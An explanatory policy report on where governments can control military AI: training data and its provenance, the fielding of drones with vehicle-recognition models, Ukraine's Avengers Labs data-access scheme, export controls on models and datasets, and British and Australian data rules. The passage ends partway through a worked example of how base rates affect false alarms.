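# Where governments can control military AI: training data, the fielding of platforms and the human role in semi-autonomous weapons

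## How a trained model becomes part of a weapon, and what a control point is

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search video for vehicles, rank possible targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, select what to strike. The governance of military AI is the set of laws, policies, contracts and procedures that governments use to try to limit these uses and keep people responsible for them. Before a weapon fires, engineers, buyers, testers and officers have all made decisions, and at many of these an authority could have imposed a condition or refused permission. A control point is a stage between collecting data and using force at which an authority can do this. Most control points concern the data from which software learns, the decisions that turn the software into a working military system, or the part a person plays when the system is in use.

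### From drone video to a fielded system

Suppose a defence ministry wants software that recognises military vehicles in drone video. Staff gather footage and cut it into still images, and annotators draw a box around each vehicle and label it as a tank, lorry, ambulance or bus. The labelled images are the training data, the examples the software learns from. Preparing them takes judgment. Someone has to decide whether a pickup truck with a gun on the back is a military vehicle, and whether footage from a dry summer will do for a war in the snow. Such choices are why *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's 2026 report on a conference of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns against treating data as a neutral record. It also relays a finding from the Dutch defence ministry that data governance, which includes settling who is responsible for data and under what rules, takes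 roughly 80 per cent of the effort of making an AI system work. Part of that effort goes into provenance, the record of where the images came from, who labelled them and how they were later changed.

During training, the software uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a label for an image. It compares the result with the annotator's label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over many images, the engineers have a model that takes in a frame of video and puts out a box, a label and usually a score for how likely the label is to be right. The weights hold what the model learned and are stored in a file that people can copy, send abroad or load into another machine. Inspecting the file may not show which footage was used to train the model.

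The ministry's engineers may well start with a model that someone else built. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme launched in 2017, reportedly started from a commercial image-recognition algorithm readily available online. According to Afina and Mannsperger, the algorithm became a warfighting tool within a month, with no fundamental redesign.

A trained model has no effect in a war until it is built into a platform, meaning a vehicle, a weapon or a command system. For example, a defense ministry might buy a model and have a contractor build it into a drone. The contractor connects the drone's camera to the model and the model's output to another system, and somebody permits the use of the result. These steps can be called platform enablement, though this is not a legal term. The same model, with the same weights, has different effects depending on where its output goes. If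 the label "tank" goes to an analyst's screen, it appears as a box around a shape. If it goes to the flight controls, the drone follows the shape. If it goes to the weapon release, it can start an attack.

Testers come next, and they have three jobs. Reliability testing checks whether the model performs as its supplier claims, such as by finding the promised share of tanks. Robustness testing checks how well it copes with images unlike its training data, such as those showing fog, snow or a street flattened by shelling. Security testing checks whether an enemy can deliberately fool it, say with a decoy or a painted pattern. Afina and Mannsperger stress that each kind of testing needs its own methods and expertise, so a good result on one is little evidence of how the model will do on the others.

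If the tests go well and the responsible officials approve, the ministry fields the drone, meaning it issues the drone to forces for operational use. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons, counts prototypes as fielded once troops have them for operations, however the department acquired them. Using a prototype in tests, exercises or experiments does not count as fielding it.

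A model keeps changing after it is fielded because the enemy adapts. When new camouflage appears and operators report missed vehicles, engineers retrain the model on fresh footage, and the drone then flies with weights that the original testers never examined. The U.S. Department of Defense requires tests of changes made after the initial operational testing, but it also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the software quickly on new data, since a slow fix leaves a known fault in service. Retraining may also happen outside a central laboratory. Federated learning, a technique developed to protect privacy, lets separate groups improve a model without pooling their data. According to Afina and Mannsperger, frontline forces now use it to train models locally without exposing their positions.

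### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Under the American directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, with no operator having to do anything more. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication. A crude weapon can therefore count as autonomous even when a far more advanced one is only semi-autonomous.

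A decision-support system differs from both. It is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, notes that there is no universally agreed definition of such systems, and the same is true of autonomous weapons.

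The vehicle model could end up in any of these categories. If it draws boxes on a screen and an analyst decides which ones to report, it is decision support. If an operator marks one particular tank and the drone homes in on it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the drone flies to an area and attacks whatever the model labels as a tank, it is an autonomous weapon, even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is less definite than these cases suggest, because it is unclear how the Pentagon reads the words "specific target groups", as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observed in July 2026.

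A system's category determines which rules apply to it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover a surveillance drone carrying the vehicle model, even if a gun crew fires at the positions the drone reports. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues for closing this gap by treating the software chain from sensors to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The definitions above come from the directive's 2023 text and may change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

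International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all categories of weapon. Users must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The weapon itself must not be indiscriminate by nature or of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

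### Maps of the life cycle

The idea of placing controls at every stage owes much to UN talks held in Geneva in 2018 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, this treaty restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. Delegations could not agree whether they needed a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons before going further, but they agreed that purely technical characteristics might not be enough to identify such weapons. They focused instead on the role of people. The chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, presented what became known as the "sunrise slide", a list of six "touch points" between humans and machines, from political direction before development to assessment after use. The United Kingdom submitted a paper on the same theme, "Human Machine Touchpoints". Reaching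 Critical Will, a disarmament group that archives the talks' documents, lists it beside American and French papers on human-machine interaction. In the UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), adopted by consensus, states affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons and that this should be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle.

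Researchers then mapped the process in more detail. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) traces this work back to a 2020 UNIDIR study of the human element in decisions on the use of force. In 2024, a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, built on such work to produce a nine-stage model. The AutoPractices Project adopted this model and asked 49 experts, including lawyers, engineers and current and former soldiers, what people at each stage could do to make sure humans keep real agency. One of its main recommendations is to fix a system's purposes and limits early, because later users can choose only among the options that earlier decisions have left open.

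Set against the vehicle-recognition example, the two lists line up roughly like this:

| The example | UN touch points, 2018 | AutoPractices stages |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry decides what it wants and what it rules out | Political direction before development | Before system development |
| Staff label video and engineers train the model | Research and development | Research and development |
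| The ministry buys the model and has it built into a drone | No separate point | Procurement and acquisition |
| Testers examine the drone and the model | Testing, evaluation and certification | Testing, evaluation, verification and validation |
| Operators train and commanders set limits on missions | Deployment, training, command and control | Education, training and human-system integration; political and strategic considerations; operational command and control |
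| An operator uses the drone or breaks off an attack | Use and abort | Tactical employment |
| The force reviews the results, then retrains or retires the model | Post-use assessment | Review, reuse or retirement |

Neither list marks when somebody connects a model to a weapon or gives data collection its own stage, although a speaker at the UNIDIR conference divided the life of data alone into eleven stages. Both lists grew out of a concern with human involvement, so they show where people take part, which is not quite the same as where somebody can refuse.

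*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) divides a system's life into ten phases, including sale and decommissioning. It focuses more on how defence ministries can steer each phase with tools they already have, namely funding, purchasing rules, doctrine and operating procedures. There is no agreed list of stages, and Afina and Mannsperger consider this a practical problem because parties with different stages in mind cannot settle who answers for a system at a given stage or which tests it must pass there. They find the end of a system's life the most neglected part. A retired drone leaves behind training data, mission logs and a working set of weights that somebody could sell or reactivate.

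### Four questions to ask of a control point

A stage on a map becomes a control point only if an authority can act there. The answers to four questions show whether it can: what exactly is controlled, who can refuse, what that authority can see, and what happens after a breach. For example, a simple rule for the vehicle model could be that no unit may use it to guide a weapon until the ministry's test office has approved it.

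The rule is ambiguous about both "the model" and "guide a weapon". "The model" might mean one file of weights, every later version of that file, or the drone with everything on board. A unit that mounts the model on an unarmed drone and passes the coordinates to an artillery battery can argue in good faith that it has not guided a weapon, even though the shells will land in the same place as if it had.

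Even a precise rule is only advice if the test office cannot withhold permission. The office might report that the model confuses ambulances with armoured carriers, and the commander who wants the drones could still field them. Developers can have even less control. A company that puts a model online for anyone to download cannot later refuse a military user unless it has kept some legal or technical control over the file.

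The power to refuse is also of little use to an authority that doesn't know what is happening. If the office approves the model in March and three units retrain it in May, the office will go on believing that the whole fleet runs the approved model unless someone keeps a register of which weights each drone carries. Afina and Mannsperger's report includes a civilian case that shows how small such an oversight can be. A financial trading firm installed a software update on only seven of its eight servers, no automated check caught the omission, and the result was catastrophic within 45 minutes of going live. What an authority can see also depends on its place in the chain. The owner of the drone footage can inspect a request before handing over any data but may learn nothing about the resulting weapon. An officer in the field sees the weapon at work but may know nothing about the footage used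 to train its model.

A rule should also state what happens when someone breaks it. If an inspector finds a drone flying with unapproved weights, the ministry might ground the drone, restore the earlier version, order new tests, discipline the officer or withhold payment from the contractor. Purchasing rules have an advantage here because, as Persi Paoli and Afina point out, developers must meet a ministry's standards to win its contracts even where those standards are not law. If a breach has no consequences, a commander who is short of drones has little reason to wait for the test office's approval.

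## Who may train on military data and obtain the resulting models

A defence ministry that owns combat footage can refuse a developer access before any model is trained. This gives the ministry lasting control only if three conditions hold. Useful combat data must be scarce, because a developer who can find equivalent footage elsewhere has no reason to accept the ministry's terms. The ministry must be able to keep outsiders from getting its footage. And losing access must still matter to a developer who has already trained a model, since otherwise the ministry can decide who starts training but has little say over how the resulting model is used.

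Ukraine is testing the argument during a war. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that Kyiv holds military data the leading AI powers need and cannot easily produce themselves, and that its terms of access give it bargaining power. The paper focuses on leverage rather than restraint. A government could also refuse access in order to limit what the models do, though Kyiv's published rules have mostly served other purposes.

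### How Ukraine lets others train on its footage

The Ukrainian cabinet created the scheme on 12 March 2026 with Resolution No. 310. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced the same day that allies could train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data, as Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). A centre inside the ministry runs the training platform, Avengers Labs. The same team built DELTA, the battle-management system that supplies most of the footage. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, and the centre is still adding more.

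The ministry has already trained its own detection system on these frames. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, and targets that everyone missed are hard to count, so the 70 per cent figure is better evidence that the data are usable than of how well the system performs.

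Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a law firm's summary of the resolution, sets out how a company gets access. The company applies by letter, describing its proposal and documenting its management, sanctions status and lack of links to Russia. It must also meet eligibility criteria, for example by being an existing defence contractor. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. If the company qualifies, the two sides sign an agreement that must fix where and for how long the company may use the ministry's software, what it pays (nothing, for Ukrainian companies), what it must keep confidential, how the ministry will monitor it and what it owes after a breach. The permission is non-exclusive, so a competitor may train on the same frames.

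Foreign defence authorities gain access through a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, states with serious failings in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, states under EU restrictions on transfers of military goods, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones.

The resolution forbids direct access that would let anyone extract, copy or transfer the footage. Companies also see only part of the archive. In CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, Ruslan Prylypko of the volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka gives the example of a company building an interceptor for Shahed attack drones. It needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles, but none of tanks or trenches. Giving it only the Shahed pictures makes the training data more relevant and reduces what a careless or dishonest partner could reveal.

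Kyiv has not published the engineering details, but in principle the developer's software processes the frames inside the ministry's system and produces a file of weights, so the developer does not need to receive the frames. The ministry's strongest barrier protects the frames, but a weapon needs the weights, which are much easier to copy and move. If each of the 5 million frames takes up one megabyte, the whole collection comes to five terabytes, which is slow to copy and hard to move unnoticed. A compact detection model with 25 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 50 megabytes, or one hundred-thousandth of the size, and fits on any memory card.

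Britain was the first foreign government to join. President Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a declaration on 24 August 2026, and a month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. These companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The Ukrainian ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

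The admission criteria on the ministry's website cover the applicant's owners, business in Russia, sanctions record and presence in occupied territory, but not what the model will do. One use the ministry describes is an unmanned system that enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If the action is an attack, the system is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Kyiv is therefore using its control over data to choose its partners and to speed up the development of autonomy. It could still write limits on use into the individual agreements.

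The permitted uses of data can also expand after the first project. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, reported that one of the first two British projects would turn fibre-optic cables into sensors and the other would develop low-power chips for unmanned systems. A defence source told her that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification. A data owner that approves a sensor project but wants a say over whether its data is later used for targeting has to ask for that in the original agreement.

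### How scarce the data are, and who can be kept out

Raw footage is plentiful, but developers lack footage that somebody has kept, gathered in one place and labelled. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting terabytes a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Steckler and Winter-Levy cite a figure of 150 terabytes of sensor data a day from American warships, of which the navy captures only a minuscule share.

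Ukraine's collection is rare under that narrower definition, but many of its 5 million frames may be of little use to any one developer. Developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that the quality of battlefield data was very inconsistent. One developer, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, considered good data and labels far more important than the quality of the model. Another pointed out that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter 200 metres away, and that thermal tracking at night differs from optical tracking by day. Each of these tasks needs its own training and evaluation. A partner may find that only a small part of the archive is relevant to its problem, and that this part is unevenly labelled.

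The United States and Israel also have a good deal of combat data, although Steckler and Winter-Levy consider it a poor substitute for Ukraine's because it comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. Russia poses a bigger problem for the claim that Ukraine's data are scarce, because it films the same war from the other side. Analysts interviewed by Euromaidan Press thought Russia was behind in organising its footage, partly because it had relied on Western servers and now needs its own cloud storage. The outlet suggested that China might provide the storage in exchange for access to useful data. China would then have footage of high-intensity drone warfare without needing Ukraine to supply it. Ukraine's data are therefore scarce mainly for countries that Russia would not supply, which are also the countries Ukraine most wants as partners.

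Synthetic images may erode the advantage further. Steckler and Winter-Levy do not think these images can replace combat footage today, but they note rapid improvement. The British-Ukrainian declaration lists synthetic data among the subjects of joint research, so Kyiv is helping Britain develop a possible substitute for Ukraine's own footage.

The central platform makes it easier to keep outsiders away, because one centre sets the terms and can change or withdraw a partner's permissions. But it protects only the data that passes through it. The footage originates with the units that fly the drones, much of it is scattered across separate databases, and Ukraine keeps some of its cloud systems abroad. Any copy outside the platform could leak. The National Guard developer who considered good labels more important than the model also warned that training images could contain highly sensitive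 information about areas of operations, tactics and targeting, so a leak could help the enemy in combat as well as rival developers.

Delaying the release of footage reduces the danger to soldiers, but partners then receive older data. This weakens Kyiv's hold on them, which depends on offering the newest footage. Older data are less useful because the front changes quickly. Russian crews fit their vehicles with cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures, and CEPA notes that a model trained on older images may no longer recognise a tank.

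Politics also limits how much Ukraine can withhold. Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that a country so dependent on its partners cannot credibly threaten to cut them off outright. If it restricts access too much, they may invest in alternatives. Kyiv can instead exchange access for other help and keep the relationship going. The British case suggests that this works, at least at the start. The UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* describes a joint effort by engineers, academics and businesses from both countries, and DroneXL (2026) reported that London was giving more than research help in return.

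### Who owns the model, and what happens when a partner leaves

Public documents do not establish who owns a model that a foreign company trains on Avengers Labs. Resolution No. 310 counts AI models developed in the project, along with programs and databases, as military-purpose goods. International transfer of the models is therefore subject to Ukrainian export control, but the state does not become their owner. Under the government's policy on defence intellectual property, adopted in April 2026, proper documents should establish who owns the results of development and who may license them. For Avengers Labs, the obvious place to do this is the ministry's agreement with each participant, but those agreements are not public.

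Ownership of a model determines whose permission a later user needs. If the Ukrainian state owned the model, a procedure in force since 2 July 2026 could apply. It allows the ministry to license state-owned defence inventions and software to individuals and companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine licensing of state-owned defense IP* (2026). If the company owned the model, Kyiv would have to rely on export law and the terms of the access agreement.

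Ukraine has also been easing its export rules. Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* describes a resolution of 1 July 2026 that replaced an effectively closed system with permits. The export control service has 30 days to review an application, most applications no longer go to an interagency commission, and the rules introduce "tacit consent". This usually means that silence counts as approval, which would be a weak safeguard for a file that nobody can recall once it is exported.

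The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* comes closest to a public rule on re-export. Under it, each side's data and assets remain sovereign, national law governs the safeguards on intellectual property and exports, and the partnership's outputs go to trusted allies "by mutual agreement". This appears to let Kyiv veto the transfer of a model to a third country. But the declaration creates no legal obligations and does not define an output, which might be a file of weights, a finished drone or a research paper. Once the weights are in Britain, exporting them again needs any licence British law requires, and Kyiv's say depends on what the company or the British government has promised.

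Suppose a British company trains a vehicle-recognition model, takes the weights to Britain with permission and later lets its agreement lapse. Kyiv can close the company's account, refuse to let it retrain the model and warn other ministries against it. If the company has broken its contract, Kyiv can also claim whatever the liability clause allows. But it cannot disable the company's copy of the model. An expiry date in the software would work only if the company left the software unaltered, and a promise to delete the weights is hard to check because an identical copy could be stored anywhere.

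If a company ends its partnership with Kyiv, its model will miss more Russian vehicles as they change, and the company will have no new Ukrainian frames to correct it with. Steckler and Winter-Levy regard this flow of new data as the centre of Kyiv's leverage, because partners who leave lose the means to keep their models current. The argument is strong for a company that wants to keep selling drones for use against Russia. It is weaker for one that sells to an army facing older or unmodified vehicles, because the model it already has may be adequate.

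The company can also slow the decline by retraining its existing model on new footage from elsewhere, which usually takes far less data than starting again. It can use the model to label that footage provisionally and have people correct the mistakes, so some of the value of the Ukrainian labels passes into a dataset that Ukraine does not control.

Kyiv could avoid the problem by keeping the weights as well as the footage, and letting partners send images to a Ukrainian server for analysis. This might work at a headquarters, but it would fail for the drones that partners most want to build. Livingstone reported that the British ministry was especially interested in technology that works when communications are degraded or satellite navigation is unavailable. A drone that has lost its link cannot send images to a server, so it has to carry the weights on board, and an enemy who recovers the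 wreck may obtain them.

Once a model has been trained, denying a partner access to military data therefore constrains that partner only if it needs the model kept up to date. To control who obtains the weights, a government has to use export law.

### What export controls cover

Export controls require a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods, software or information abroad. Governments publish lists of controlled items, some military and some "dual-use", which have both civilian and military applications. Many of these lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which participating states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The controls were not designed for trained models, but according to a SIPRI paper, algorithms, training data and models can fall under them as either "software" or "technology", each of which has its own test.

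Software needs a licence if it is on a control list. It may also need one if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item, such as a program that gives a controlled missile a particular function. States interpret this phrase differently, so the same program may need a licence in one country but not in another.

Technology means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It includes plans, formulae, models and manuals, and could conceivably include training data. A licence is needed only if the information is "required", not merely useful, for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions of a listed item.

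The controls generally do not apply to software or information in the public domain, software on unrestricted retail sale or basic scientific research, even where an item otherwise seems to qualify. However, "catch-all" rules can cover unlisted items exported for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, or for military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The military end-use rule does not cover an unlisted model sold to the army of a state under no embargo, even if everyone involved knows how the army plans to use it.

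In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) go further, covering weapons on a munitions list, technical data about them and "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design or integrate such weapons. According to Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026), a company can provide such a service without sending a file, for instance by advising on a targeting system in a video call. Giving a foreign engineer inside the United States access to controlled code can also count as an export. An American firm that sent staff to Kyiv to tune a guidance model might therefore need permission for their help, in addition to any permission it needed for the footage and the weights.

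### Classifying an algorithm, a set of images and a guidance model

A general object-detection algorithm learns to find whatever its user has labelled. It may end up in a weapon, but it could equally count cars or inspect fruit. It isn't specially designed for a controlled item, and it is so general that it would seldom count as "required" for one. If its developer has published it, the public-domain exemption generally applies too. SIPRI reaches the same result for basic learning algorithms, even where the finished model that uses them needs a licence. Project Maven reportedly started with a general object-detection algorithm, so leaving the category uncontrolled has military consequences. Controlling it would disrupt a great deal of civilian work and would probably come too late, since copies are already in circulation.

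A labelled set of thermal images of tanks is much harder to classify. Thermal video from a hillside camera is just a record of warm objects, but the collection's purpose becomes clear as people select the frames with tanks, label each tank's type and add views from the angles at which a missile would approach. SIPRI calls this a growing degree of intentionality and suggests using it as evidence in classification. Such evidence is easier to find because many arms producers make or commission their own datasets, and an order for images that suit one missile's seeker shows their intended use.

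But purpose alone does not satisfy the test for technology. The exporter could argue that the images contain information about tanks, not the missile, and that a different set would have trained the seeker just as well. An official could answer that the seeker does not reach its controlled performance without images of this kind. It is not very clear which argument the word "required" supports. American rules are similarly unclear. Friling Law advises that a dataset may be controlled if it reflects the performance of listed weapons, encodes targeting parameters or includes simulations based on controlled missions. Plain pictures of Russian tanks do none of these things, but labels giving the range at which a particular missile should lock on might.

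Ukraine avoids much of this argument for its own scheme. Resolution No. 310 lists databases and data compilations from the project as military-purpose goods, so an official can check where a dataset was made instead of judging how necessary it is to a missile. This is easier, but it works only for a government that runs the project and keeps its records.

The finished guidance model is the clearest of the three cases. Engineers have trained it to follow a vehicle and send steering commands to an attack drone. If the drone is a controlled item, the model is software specially designed for its use, and the exporter needs a licence. Friling Law thinks American officials are unlikely to treat the AI in such a system as separable from the weapon, and that the weights may be controlled as well.

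Whether a model needs a licence is unclear if it was first built for civilian use. A company might sell tracking software for filming cyclists, which an arms maker then loads unchanged into a drone that chases lorries. Nobody designed or modified the software for a weapon, so its original sale may have needed no licence, although it now does the same job as the controlled model. If the arms maker retrains it on images of military vehicles, the new version may count as "modified" and need a licence. The two versions could differ by only a few hours of training, which a licensing officer would need to know about but might not be able to detect from the weights.

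### Why breaches are hard to find, and SIPRI's remedies

SIPRI notes that transfers of algorithms, data and models are almost always intangible. A model can leave a country as an upload, a shared password or a file on an employee's laptop, and customs officers, who can inspect a crate, will not see it go. To prove a violation, the authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics, which means examining computers and access logs for signs of what people copied or sent. They may have no reason to investigate unless an employee reports the transfer or the model turns up in a captured weapon.

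Much therefore depends on exporters policing themselves, and some do not know that they are exporters. A university group that shares a trained model with a colleague abroad may see it as ordinary collaboration. A company may have a compliance office for its hardware but no record of who can open its code repository. Proper access controls help exporters comply and leave evidence for investigators. Avengers Labs has an advantage here, because if the ministry logs each training run and each file that leaves, it knows which models each company has taken. After that, like any other exporting authority, it relies largely on the companies to police themselves.

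American companies caught breaching ITAR risk fines, criminal charges and exclusion from defence trade, so a firm that depends on government contracts has good reason to be careful. A foreign buyer who already has the model's weights has much less to lose, and punishing the seller does not recover the weights.

SIPRI proposes that states first specify which end uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. It notes that no agreed rule currently identifies which military applications deserve special restriction. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess the risk that an export will contribute to serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law, but licensing officers still have to work out what that means for a model that ranks targets. A list of sensitive uses would help if states could agree on what counts as fully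 autonomous.

It also asks governments to publish guidance on when a dataset is "required" and when software is "specially designed or modified". This guidance would most help honest exporters who cannot tell whether the thermal images need a licence. It might also reduce the differences between countries that give companies a reason to export from wherever officials interpret the terms most loosely.

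Another suggestion is to add particular AI technologies, such as facial recognition (SIPRI's example), to the Wassenaar or EU export control lists, with technical parameters for their software and data. Exporters could then classify a model more easily by measuring it against the parameters. But the parameters would need frequent revision, and a developer might keep a model just below a threshold and let the customer finish training it.

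The broadest proposal would extend military end-use controls beyond countries under UN embargo to other high-risk destinations and users. The cyclist-tracking software could then need a licence if the seller knew it was going to an army with a record of attacking civilians. Such controls suit general-purpose models better than a control list does, because the same model can be harmless with one customer and dangerous with another. But they depend on the seller knowing the customer, and someone who puts a model online for anyone to use has no customer to check. SIPRI also accepts that controls cannot cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting research and trade.

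### China's technology catalogue

China's export catalogue names some AI technologies directly. In August 2020, the commerce and science ministries added speech recognition and personalised content recommendation, among other things. The tests that SIPRI describes, by contrast, are often based on how closely software relates to a weapon or other listed item. An exporter of a technology on China's list has less need to argue over what was "specially designed" for a missile. However, such a list also covers technologies with mainly civilian uses, such as software that recommends videos.

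A government that lists AI technologies by name could control the transfer of a model while still letting foreigners use it through a website or programming interface. Ukraine makes a similar distinction when it lets partners train models on its footage without possessing the footage. For intelligence analysts with a good connection, remote access may be nearly as useful as having a copy of the model. A drone that must keep working when its signals are jammed needs the weights on board, so a rule limited to transfers could still cover the models used in such drones.

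## What governments can require of the training data itself

An authority that funds, buys or approves a military AI model can set conditions on its training data. Controls on who receives the data do not ensure their quality, because an authorised partner can still train a drone on mislabelled frames or on footage from a single summer. The authority can require that the developer know where the data came from, that the labels be accurate, that the data cover the conditions in which troops will use the model, that the data be free from tampering, and that everyone handling personal data obey the law. These requirements are all easy to write into a policy, but inspectors can check some far better than others.

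### British and Australian policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets unusually detailed rules, using "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) is shorter and relies mostly on general principles.

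| Requirement | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Known provenance | Compulsory from collection onwards, including for data from third parties | No specific rule for training data |
| Accurate labels | Recommended | No specific rule |
| Coverage of the conditions of use | Developers must state the data distributions for training and testing; complete and balanced data are recommended | No specific rule, though the technology must perform reliably in well-defined uses |
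| Protection against tampering | Compulsory security analysis and version control of data | The technology must be resilient to interference |
| Lawful handling of personal data | Developers must document legal and ethical compliance | General duty to obey domestic and international law |

British developers must also keep separate data for training, for their own testing and for verification by an independent team. Otherwise, a model could score well on pictures it had effectively memorised.

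The policy's requirements are weaker than the word "must" suggests. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. A team that cannot fully meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A project could therefore go ahead for some time with incomplete provenance records, provided somebody had accepted the risk.

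Australia relies more on a named person. At each stage of a system's life, an Accountable Officer answers for it, documents its risks and limits, and passes that written record to the next officer. Designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias "where it can be reasonably anticipated". An officer could set strict data rules for a particular project under this policy, but a later inspector would have no common standard for judging them.

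### Where the data came from and who labelled them

CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by the UNIDIR researchers Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, proposes twelve questions for tracing a dataset. They include who collected the data and why, how it was processed, whether it was sold and on what terms, which laws apply, and whether a developer has already trained a model on it. The paper also suggests that each state appoint a chief AI data officer, who would be responsible for knowing the answers.

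An inspector can test such records by picking frames at random and tracing each one to a flight, a camera and an annotator. The inspector can also use digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file, to confirm that the dataset in the archive is the one the ministry approved.

Omissions are much harder to find. Perfect records for 100,000 frames will not reveal another 20,000 that the engineers used but never recorded. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes attacks in which an outsider probes a model to find out whether a particular item was in its training data. An inspector could use the same technique, but would need a suspect image to test and would learn only the probability that it was used. If frontline units train their models locally through federated learning, a central inspector may never see the frames.

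Records of training data are usually less complete when a ministry starts from someone else's model. A contractor can document every thermal image it added and still know little about the millions of pictures used to train the underlying commercial model. British policy requires the person responsible for the risk to obtain enough information about an existing model, including its known errors and weaknesses, before reusing it. Suppliers that use third-party software must explain why it does not undermine confidence in the result, but this explanation does not document the missing data.

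Labels are easier to audit because the inspector can redo them. Suppose a second team relabels 1,000 randomly chosen vehicles and finds 30 mistakes. The error rate in the whole set is then probably between 2 and 4 per cent. But if only one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, the sample contains about five ambulances, and half the ambulance labels in the whole set could be wrong without much effect on the overall error rate. The inspector therefore needs a separate, larger sample of each class in which a mistake could lead to an unlawful attack.

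Relabelling also fails when both teams are given the same image and it doesn't show enough to label it correctly. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned may look exactly like one still in civilian use, so two annotators can agree on "civilian" and both be wrong. Only other intelligence would reveal the error. A correct label can also go out of date, as when a target record still lists a building as military after its use has changed.

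### Why "representative data" is hard to specify

A rule might require representative test data, but the test results depend heavily on what the data represent. Suppose a model finds 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, about 98 per cent of its alarms are correct. On a road where only 10 trucks in 1,000 are military, the same model gives on average 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so about 32 per cent are correct.

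| Military trucks in every 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 5% |

The model is the same in every row, but civilian trucks become so numerous that a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are military trucks to find. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 98 per cent figure, but an officer who relied on it on the third road would be wrong about two alarms in three.

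For 90 per cent of alarms to be right on that road, the model could wrongly flag only about one civilian truck in 1,000. Even if testers saw no false alarms, they would need about 3,000 civilian trucks to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in 1,000. The trucks would all have to be different, since 3,000 frames of one truck are close to a single observation.

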